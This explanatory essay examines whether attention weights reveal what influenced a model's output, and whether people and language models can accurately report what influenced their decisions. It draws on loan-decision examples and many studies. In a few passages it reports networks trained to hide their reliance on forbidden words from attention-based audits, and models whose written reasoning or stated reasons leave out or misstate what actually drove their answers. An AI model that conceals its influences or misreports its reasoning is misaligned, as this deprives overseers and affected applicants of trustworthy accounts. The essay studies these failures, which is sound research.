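The match between query and key, q·kⱼ, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and d is how many numbers each contains. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

Suppose a position in the bank's language model reads a comma and the words "income" and "defaulted":

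| Token | Match score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 2.08 | 0.8 | (0.01, 0.02) | (0.008, 0.016) |
| "income" | 0 | 0.1 | (3, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| "defaulted" | 0 | 0.1 | (−2, 6) | (−0.2, 0.6) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (0.108, 0.716). The comma has 80% of the attention weight, but removing its contribution would only change the output to (0.1, 0.7). "Defaulted" has an eighth of the comma's weight and contributes about 35 times as much.

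The comma's weight does affect the output, because the weights must add up to 1 and it leaves only 0.2 for the two words. Without the comma, each word would get 0.5 and the output would be (0.5, 3.5), about five times as large. A head can therefore keep its output small by putting a large weight on a value close to zero.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in Google's transformer BERT. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that this token gets very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its weight, and by this measure the separator contributed little. The larger the separator's weight, the shorter its value vector tended to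 be (a rank correlation of −0.69), while for ordinary words the two were almost unrelated (−0.06).

### The dispute that began in 2019

The best-known dispute about attention weights was mostly about simpler networks called LSTMs, which classified texts such as film reviews. These networks read a text word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also carries information about the surrounding words. A single attention step then averages the vectors, and a final layer classifies the average.

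Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's influence, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested the first claim by comparing the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the weights on film reviews had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. For posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1.

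To test the second claim, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one scathing review, the network had put a large weight on "waste". Moving that weight to other words, especially "was", left the prediction the same. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" would be misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights there changed the prediction, probably because only a few words indicated the diagnosis.

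Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not "ground truth" either. Both can give low scores to words that substitute for each other, such as "waste" and "awful" in the same review, so attention weights could correctly mark both words and still correlate poorly with these measures. Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which left out any influence a word had by changing those weights. Leave-one-out scores include that influence, though, and gave similar results.

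Their comparison with a simpler network is more convincing. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The LSTM mixes information between words, so the weight at the position of "waste" applies to a vector that may describe half the sentence. This mixing probably caused much of the disagreement, since the texts and the measure of influence were the same for both networks.

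Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the easier question of whether the weights show which of these mixed vectors matter. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In networks that attended to whole sentences, neither change affected the classification of 84% to 90% of documents. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the largest weight changed the classification. The largest weight was therefore a better guide than a random one, but most decisions didn't depend on it.

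Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another until the classification changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every network that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They judged both rankings by their effect on the decision instead of treating gradients as the correct answer, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation between two imperfect measures.

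Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand breaks the network. Jain and Wallace had also found new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Even if another set of weights gives the same prediction, the original weights may still be an explanation, though not the only one.

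They also proposed their own tests, the simplest of which forces a network to weight all words equally. On news articles, this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 (out of 1), so little could be learned about attention from that task. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the network from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. For notes on patients without diabetes, they varied widely, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

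Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its weights were far from the original's. To find out whether these new weights were any good, they gave them to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and compared the results with other sets of weights:

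| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks and practically tied on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary and do pick out words that help with the task. But the original LSTM's decision may not have depended on those words. A list of the words a doctor would look for might also have helped the simple network, even though such a list contains no information about the LSTM.

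*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that training the alternative networks to imitate the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes them towards similar weights and so limits the search for different ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce weights different from the original's when the task was answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may affect the output more in those tasks. Other researchers found that random weights hardly affected text classification, but equal weights made machine translation much worse.

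Some of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the inputs responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be wary of attention weights. But they pointed out that some researchers only want a *plausible* explanation, one that makes sense to a person, and that other explanations can exist without undermining it. I think a plausible explanation is of little use to the refused loan applicant, who already has one in the bank's letter.

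In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why people who want to know which words mattered use attention weights, when other methods measure exactly that. Gradients, leave-one-out and similar methods cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Convenience is a weak reason for using attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They still thought attention was worth studying for its own sake, and warned that the alternatives also have faults, such as testing networks on unnatural inputs.

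### Attention sinks and position in language models

Most current language models are *decoders*, which predict the next token and let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. They have many layers, each with many attention heads, so there is no single set of attention weights to draw as a heat map.

Attention weights also tend to be very high on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens *attention sinks*. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports one found while measuring how attention falls with distance in a small Llama model. The average weight on a token 80 places back was about 10% of the weight on a token 5 places back. At exactly 100 places, it jumped to more than three and a half times the weight at 5 places because the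 sampling had landed on the start of the text. A heat map of a loan file could therefore highlight its opening words even if they were only the bank's letterhead.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the weights from all layers. Both begin with a diagram in which every token has a point at every layer, and links show which points read from which. A position also carries its own vector forward without any attention, so each link has the strength:

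c = ½ × (average attention weight + 1 if the link stays at the same position)

*Attention rollout* multiplies the attention weights along each route from an input token to the answer, then adds the products across routes. *Attention flow* treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is its attention weight, and calculates the most water that could flow from the token to the answer.

In a decoder, both methods favour early tokens because information moves only forwards, which gives early tokens more routes to the answer position. With two layers, a token one place before the answer position has two routes, since its information can move in either the first layer or the second. A token three places before has four, since after the first layer its information can be at its own position, the answer position, or either position in between. With 28 layers, the token just before the answer position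 has 28 routes, and one that is 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. If all links were equally strong, rollout would be proportional to the number of routes, and flow would rise linearly with distance from the answer position.

Flow has this problem even when the links differ. The flow from a token can't exceed the total strength of the last-layer links to the answer from that token and every later one. This limit includes all the links for the first token, and it never rises from one token to the next.

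Abnar and Zuidema expected a bias towards early tokens in decoders and suggested correcting for it, but people have used the methods without the correction. *AtMan* (2023) proposes a different method and compares it with rollout, adapted to a decoder, on finding the text relevant to a question. Rollout had an average precision of 23.1 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the new method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a more modest claim for rollout, using it to describe how attention connects the inputs, not how the network's internal vectors change.

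### The path of least resistance

In October 2026, Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, proposed using only the best route. They treat each link as a wire with a resistance of 1/c and score a token by the route with the lowest total resistance:

RIFT score = 1 / (smallest sum of 1/c along any route to the answer)

Suppose a network has three layers and the weights that positions give themselves are negligible. Staying at a position then has a strength of ½ and a resistance of 2. If the answer position gives "defaulted" a weight of 0.4 in the second layer, that link has a strength of 0.2 and a resistance of 5. The route's total resistance is 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, for a score of 0.11. With a weight of 0.02, the total would be 104 and the score about 0.01. One weak link is enough to give a route a low score, and billions of other weak routes don't compensate for it. If all links were equally strong,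 every token would get the same score regardless of its position.

To see whether the scores predict influence, Jin and colleagues replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, and measured how much the network's preference for its answer changed. They tried two random replacements for each token and averaged the sizes of the two changes. They tested four networks from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Of the 576 prompts, 448 were artificial, such as a list of records from which the network had to look up a letter, and 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers had first expected a score that added up many routes to work, but switched to RIFT after a trial on other prompts. They then decided which comparisons to make before measuring anything on the 576 prompts.

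RIFT's rank correlation with the replacement effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across nine sets of prompts. This was higher than the correlations for rollout, flow and distance from the answer in all 27 comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, so the ranking gave no information beyond the tokens' order.

A correlation of 0.6 is better than it sounds, because the effect of replacing a token depends on what replaces it. The effects of two random replacements of the same tokens correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's predictions correlated with the effects of a single replacement at 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between two replacements. Averaging two replacements reduces the noise, and Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.86 to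 0.91 with that average, so RIFT could still improve considerably.

Raw weights also did fairly well. Jin and colleagues scored each token by its largest attention weight from the answer position in any layer, averaged over heads. This method trailed RIFT by 0.03 to 0.20. The two are closely related, because the best route from the token holding the answer nearly always went to the answer position in a single step. Adding up all the routes seems to have lost information that was already in the weights.

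The results also weaken the case for using gradients instead, since gradient times input had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with the replacement effects on the artificial prompts. It may have done badly because swapping one word for another is a large change. Replacing the tokens is still the more direct measure, but it took 4.4 seconds per Wikipedia prompt on the smaller network, compared with about a thousandth of a second for RIFT once the network had run.

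RIFT is much better at finding the relevant words than at ranking the others. On the Wikipedia questions, it ranked the word containing the answer first in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. On the artificial prompts, simply marking the words in the relevant records would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33, though the effects of replacing those words were small and noisy. The tests used prompts of at most 307 tokens, networks of at most 4 billion parameters, and single-token answers, so a model that reads a whole loan file and writes a page about it might behave differently.

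### Moving attention and watching the output

A correlation can't show that a network needed to put its attention where it did. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested this by changing the weights. They theorized that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model retain earlier text, so they added a constant to these tokens' match scores in every head and layer. If the theory was right and the tokens helped through attention, the models should have used context better.

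The change increased the average weight on these tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither GPT-2 nor this Llama model improved significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances but got slightly worse at long ones, so the net effect was about zero. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but the researchers ran it with only two random seeds.

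This is good evidence that giving function words more attention does not improve a model, but weaker evidence about whether the original weights reflected influence. The extra attention went to tokens chosen by grammatical type, and those tokens may have had nothing more to contribute. The increase was also small in OPT, where the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The researchers confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, although many of the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 places back.

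Dangal and Shakya also compared models on how quickly their attention falls with distance and how well they retrieve a fact. At 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5%. Llama's attention fell more steeply, so we would expect it to do worse if attention limited retrieval. Dangal and Shakya instead describe the result as the opposite of what we would predict from the attention curves. Two models are too few to establish a link in either direction, and this comparison shouldn't count as evidence against one.

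Two other studies from 2026 looked for differences in attention that might explain differences in behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied instructions not to use a particular word. The average weight on the words "Do not" was 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it used the word anyway. The weight on the forbidden word was nearly the same too, at 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* compared five kinds of inserted message in 36 matched cases, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. These averages over heads could hide a difference in the few heads that matter, but they are what people usually display.

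### Averages over a whole document

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, October 2026) found a closer match between attention and influence by measuring them over a whole document instead of for one answer. A token's *marginal attention* adds up the weights it receives from every later position and every head, each multiplied by the length of the token's value vector. Its *marginal influence* adds up how sensitive the network's predictions at all those positions are to a small change in the token. Like the other gradient measures, marginal influence is a slope.

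With the effect of position removed, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.635 across 85 documents in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Without the value vectors, the correlation fell to 0.534, which supports Kobayashi and colleagues' case for including them. RIFT, however, gained nothing from them and did slightly worse with them on Wikipedia text. Some agreement is mathematically expected because, if the attention weights stay fixed, a head's direct contribution from a token is the token's attention weight times its value vector. Marginal attention therefore approximates part of the slope, as long as the contributions of different heads don't cancel out.

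But the correlation may come as much from the text as from the network. Across 67 language models, each model's marginal attention had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document. The influence scores of Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, agreed with the transformers' marginal attention about as well as a transformer's influence scores did. Some words probably help any model that predicts text well, and both measures give them high scores. Marginal attention is therefore a reasonable guide to which words matter in a document generally, but a word could rank high because it affected hundreds of predictions and still have no effect on the word "refuse".

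### Attention in a driving model

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested attention in PlanT 2.0, a transformer that drives a simulated car. Its input is the route, the road layout and a list of nearby objects, such as cars and pedestrians. For more than 80,000 scenes, they removed each object in turn and recorded how the planned speed and path changed. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They chose these limits because just reordering the list sometimes changed the plan, but the changes were below the limits in 99% of cases.

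They then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention weights alone, using the last layer, the sum over all layers and heads, or rollout. In each scene they ranked the objects by attention and counted those above a sharp drop in the scores as relevant. The last layer gave the worst results. The sum found the largest number of relevant objects, while rollout produced fewer false positives.

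Under a lenient definition of a sharp drop, the sum identified the relevant object 98.3% of the time on a straight road with one lane in each direction and one relevant object, and about 85% of the time at an intersection with one relevant object. When two objects were relevant, it identified only about 48% of them. Under a strict definition, between 18.5% and 52.0% of the objects it identified were relevant, depending on the type of road.

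Attention usually favoured the car directly ahead. The researchers suggest that PlanT learned this from the expert program it was trained to imitate, which sets its speed based on the car in front. In one scene, attention highlighted a car ahead that was leaving the intersection but not another that was about to cross PlanT's path. Removing the second car changed the plan, so PlanT must have been using information about that car.

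Some of the objects counted as false alarms may have mattered to the plan. If two slow cars are in line ahead, removing either one alone may not change the plan, so both could count as irrelevant, like the house and the guarantor under the OR rule. This problem can't explain the objects that attention missed, because removing any one of them changed the plan.

### What attention weights are good for

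Attention weights record only how strongly a head weighted each position in a given layer, but they record it exactly. Someone studying how a network moves information needs them and should also look at the value vectors.

Attention weights are also useful for narrowing a search. An auditor with a 300-sentence loan file could use a single-route score to choose the ten most promising sentences, then replace each one and run the model again. A change in the output would be evidence that the sentence had influenced it, and the weights would spare the auditor from testing all 300. The auditor should also test some low-scoring sentences, since the driving model's attention missed about half of the relevant objects when there were two.

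Attention weights are also useful for saving memory. Language models store keys and values for the text they process, and engineers can discard some of these entries when the text is long. Maiorca and colleagues used attention to decide how many entries each head should keep. With a quarter of the entries left, Qwen3-8B scored 95.0 on a test of long texts, compared with 95.4 when it kept them all. With a sixteenth left, the score fell to 73.3. Engineers can check this use directly by measuring the model's performance, and it doesn't require the weights to explain any particular answer.

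A small attention weight can't show that a bank's model ignored an applicant's postcode. The model may have copied information about the postcode to other positions and used it from there. A developer could also hide the model's reliance on the postcode. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained networks to put little weight on forbidden words while still relying on them. A better test is to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

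## Can people and language models say what influenced them?

The easiest way to find out what influenced a decision is to ask the person or program that made it. To check the answer, researchers compare it with the measured influence of each input. They have done this with people since the 1970s and more recently with language models.

### The case against self-reports

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave a pair's position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

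In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers had chosen some pairs to prompt particular answers, such as "ocean" and "moon" for the brand name Tide. These pairs raised the average frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

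People also reported influences that didn't exist. Students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people judge which causes are plausible rather than observing what influences them. They make these judgments using theories they mostly share with others in their culture. For example, sheerness is a plausible reason to like a pair of stockings, but position on a table is not. People's explanations can therefore be right only when the real influence happens to be plausible.

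Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea with a job application. Women read about an applicant for a counselling job, and the researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect them. The table gives the correlations:

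| Rating | Women's reports and actual effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where most people have a clear idea of what ought to count. The observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

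### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The participants' own reasons may also have been partly right. A student might have answered "Tide" partly because her mother used it, even if she would have thought of another brand without the word pair.

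The stockings are also an unusual case because there was no difference in quality to report. A slight preference for the right-hand side can decide between identical pairs but might not affect the choice if one pair had a hole in it.

Smith and Miller published the main early criticism in 1978. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that nobody could disprove, had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies, and had defined causes in a way that denied participants the information they needed. When they reanalysed the job application experiment, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes.

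The objection about causes seems especially strong. The effect of the spilled coffee was the difference between two groups' average ratings, but each woman read only one version of the application. To report the effect correctly, she had to know how she would have rated an applicant who hadn't spilled anything. Each correlation in the table also compares averages for only five details, too few for a precise estimate, and averages can't show whether the women most affected by the coffee were the ones who said so.

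In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that participants' answers could reflect what they thought the experimenters expected. They also objected to treating agreement between participants and observers as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. A passenger's correct guess that a driver stopped because of a red light doesn't show that the driver was also guessing.

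More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing why it seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an inspector who wants to know about influence, which is a question about causes.

### When people know their own weights

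Recent experiments have found much better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between two options described by nine features. In two studies the options were imaginary rental homes, with features such as size and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature and what strategy they had used. The researchers fitted decision weights to each person's choices and compared them with the reported weights.

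The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. It may have been lower for films partly because films with good plots often have good dialogue too, which would make the fitted weights less certain.

These results could exaggerate what people know. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one feature, so naming it was enough for a perfect score. Without them, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People might also have scored well by knowing which features they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted features, the correlations were still good for homes (0.71 and 0.80) but only moderate for films (0.42).

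People were less accurate about their strategies. They had to say whether they relied on a single feature, whether they gave equal weight to every feature they used, and whether they considered only which option was better on each feature, not by how much. Between 35% and 47% got all three answers right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. They predicted the accuracy of the strategy reports almost perfectly, but expected an average correlation of only 0.44 for the weights. Three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty predicted the lowest correlations, averaging 0.32.

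Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. No measured trait reliably predicted who would be accurate, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves. A lender who is sure she knows what influenced her decision may therefore be no more reliable than one who has doubts.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess?

Someone could report their weights accurately without special access to their own thinking. They might guess from what most people want in a home, or infer what they cared about from their past choices.

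To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each new participant all the choices one earlier participant made. These observers estimated that person's weights and strategy, and earned more money for better estimates. They had the same general knowledge about homes and films as the people who made the choices, and saw the same evidence. This was a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers had only a summary of the situation.

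The observers did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. But the people who made the choices scored 0.80 and 0.57, even though nobody paid them for accuracy. A careful outsider can therefore infer some, but not all, of what people report about themselves.

The extra accuracy might still have come from something other than introspection, such as remembering having rejected small flats in the past and inferring that size had mattered this time too. Two findings count against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, and observers were no more accurate about people whose age and background were similar to their own. Morris and colleagues don't consider the question settled. They suggest changing people's choices with a subtle visual cue whose effect nobody would expect, then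 asking people what changed.

The position of the stockings was a cue of roughly this kind, and people failed to report it. The two lines of research may therefore both be right. People often know how they weighed features listed in a table, but may know little about influences they never thought of as reasons. For example, a lender might accurately describe how she uses income and debt but not know that she is stricter just before lunch.

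### Why parents did worse

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about people choosing schools. Policies that let parents choose their children's school assume that parents know what matters to them. In four studies, parents and other adults chose between imaginary high schools, then reported how much weight they gave each feature, such as the graduation rate. The average correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Depending on the study, using the stated weights instead of the fitted ones would have changed 16% to 21% of the choices.

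Part of the gap between these results and those of Morris and colleagues comes from how they were calculated. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer took one feature at a time and compared people. Suppose every lender gives income about 60% of the weight, debt 30% and the postcode 10%, with small differences between lenders. If they all report those figures with small random errors, the correlation within each lender will be close to 1. But the correlation between lenders for income will be close to 0, because their reports don't show which lenders give income slightly more weight. The school studies therefore tested whether people knew how they differed from each other, which is harder.

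Morris and colleagues also gave people credit for knowing the direction of a preference, such as wanting less traffic, whereas the school weights were percentages and had no direction.

Another difference is the amount of data. In the first school study, each of 191 people made only 14 choices, from which the researchers had to estimate the weights of seven features. Cash and Oppenheimer checked how much this mattered by simulating people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. These simulated choosers had an average correlation of only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants, so imprecise measurement explains only some of the shortfall. The simulated choosers never made a careless choice, though, so the best score real people could achieve was probably somewhat lower than 0.79.

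The instructions may have made a difference too. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. They also fitted models of several possible strategies to participants' choices. Only about 40% of participants weighed and added up the features in the standard way, so a researcher who assumes that everyone does may mistake a correct report for an error.

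### Teaching language models new preferences

Researchers can control what a language model learns, which allows a cleaner test of self-knowledge. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat, and gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

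The models learned the preferences well. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature on the character's behalf. The reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The original models, without the new training, served as a comparison, much as human observers did. Their answers correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. The trained models also couldn't have worked out their weights by rereading their choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

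Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The result for new characters is harder to interpret because a model presumably chooses for an unfamiliar character using common sense about what that character would want, so a common-sense guess about the model's weights could also be right. The training may also have taught the models how to express a preference as a number.

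These experiments show that a model can report something true about itself that it was never told, but they don't show how. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself as choosing that way, without the model inspecting its own workings. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

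A model that can report an influence when asked may not mention it otherwise. In other experiments, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer, and check whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does but never mentions the hint, its explanation has left out an influence on its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that the reasoning that models write out can be unfaithful in this way. The student who answered "Tide" without mentioning the ocean and the moon is a close human parallel. In both cases, the omission alone doesn't show whether the model or the student would have reported the influence if asked directly.

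### Testing the stated reason

A correlation between weights describes a general policy, but an applicant wants to know the reason for one decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the feature that mattered most. Each option had four features rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

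They fitted weights to each model's choices, then multiplied each feature's weight by the difference between the two options on that feature to get its contribution to a new choice. They called the feature that contributed most to the predicted option the "driver" of the choice. For example, if a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and one drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2. Safety is the driver, although efficacy has the larger weight. Some wrong answers may come from the model naming the feature it usually weights most instead of the one that drove the particular choice.

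The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, and the feature the model named matched the inferred driver 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software choices to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy choices. When the researchers replaced one of the drug features with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't picking features at random.

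Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two features contributed almost equally, so naming the second was hardly an error. The models' answers disagreed with the inferred driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were most similar, compared with 11% in the quarter where the two differed most.

A mismatch could also mean that the fitted weights were wrong and the model's explanation was right. Freedman and Toni checked this in three of their settings by removing features from 314 cases in which the weights and the explanation disagreed. Removing the feature inferred from the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the feature the model stated changed it in 36.0%. Setting the feature to "medium" for both options gave similar results, at 59.6% and 30.6%. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models sometimes give different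 answers to the same problem, but this should affect both figures. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide to influence, though the stated feature often mattered too.

Tests on financial tasks have also found unreliable explanations. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked three small language models to estimate the chance that borrowers would repay real loans. They also asked whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The answers often failed to match the features' SHAP values. But the second question gave only a feature's name, without an applicant's details, so a model could answer with a theory about lending, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers judged details in general terms. A one-word answer also can't describe the effect of a feature such as home ownership, which may help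 or harm an applicant depending on its value.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) compares the explanations Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT gave for its economic forecasts with estimates of what influenced them. The researchers used a second network to translate the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, such as monetary policy, and used gradients to estimate how much each concept contributed to the output. The model's explanations differed starkly from these estimates, although gradients can miss influence, as earlier examples showed.

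### Naming the right factors and ranking them

An explanation can name the right factors but rank them in the wrong order, or it can leave out an important factor but rank the rest correctly. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested for both errors. They report results for eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, so that model accounts for half of every average. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

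In one task, the models read 100 invented client profiles with 18 features each and chose one of 13 financial advisers for each client. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages of different kinds, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. After each decision, the models ranked the three factors that had influenced it most, choosing from a fixed list of names. The list mattered because models answering in their own words changed most of the wording each time the researchers repeated the question.

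The researchers then changed the inputs to calculate necessity and sufficiency scores. For necessity, they replaced one fact about the client with the most different alternative, or deleted one risky passage. For sufficiency, they kept one fact and marked the other 17 as unknown, or kept one risky passage and deleted the others. They ran each altered input three times. The averages were:

| Measure | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
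|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Cases where an unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Cases where an unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

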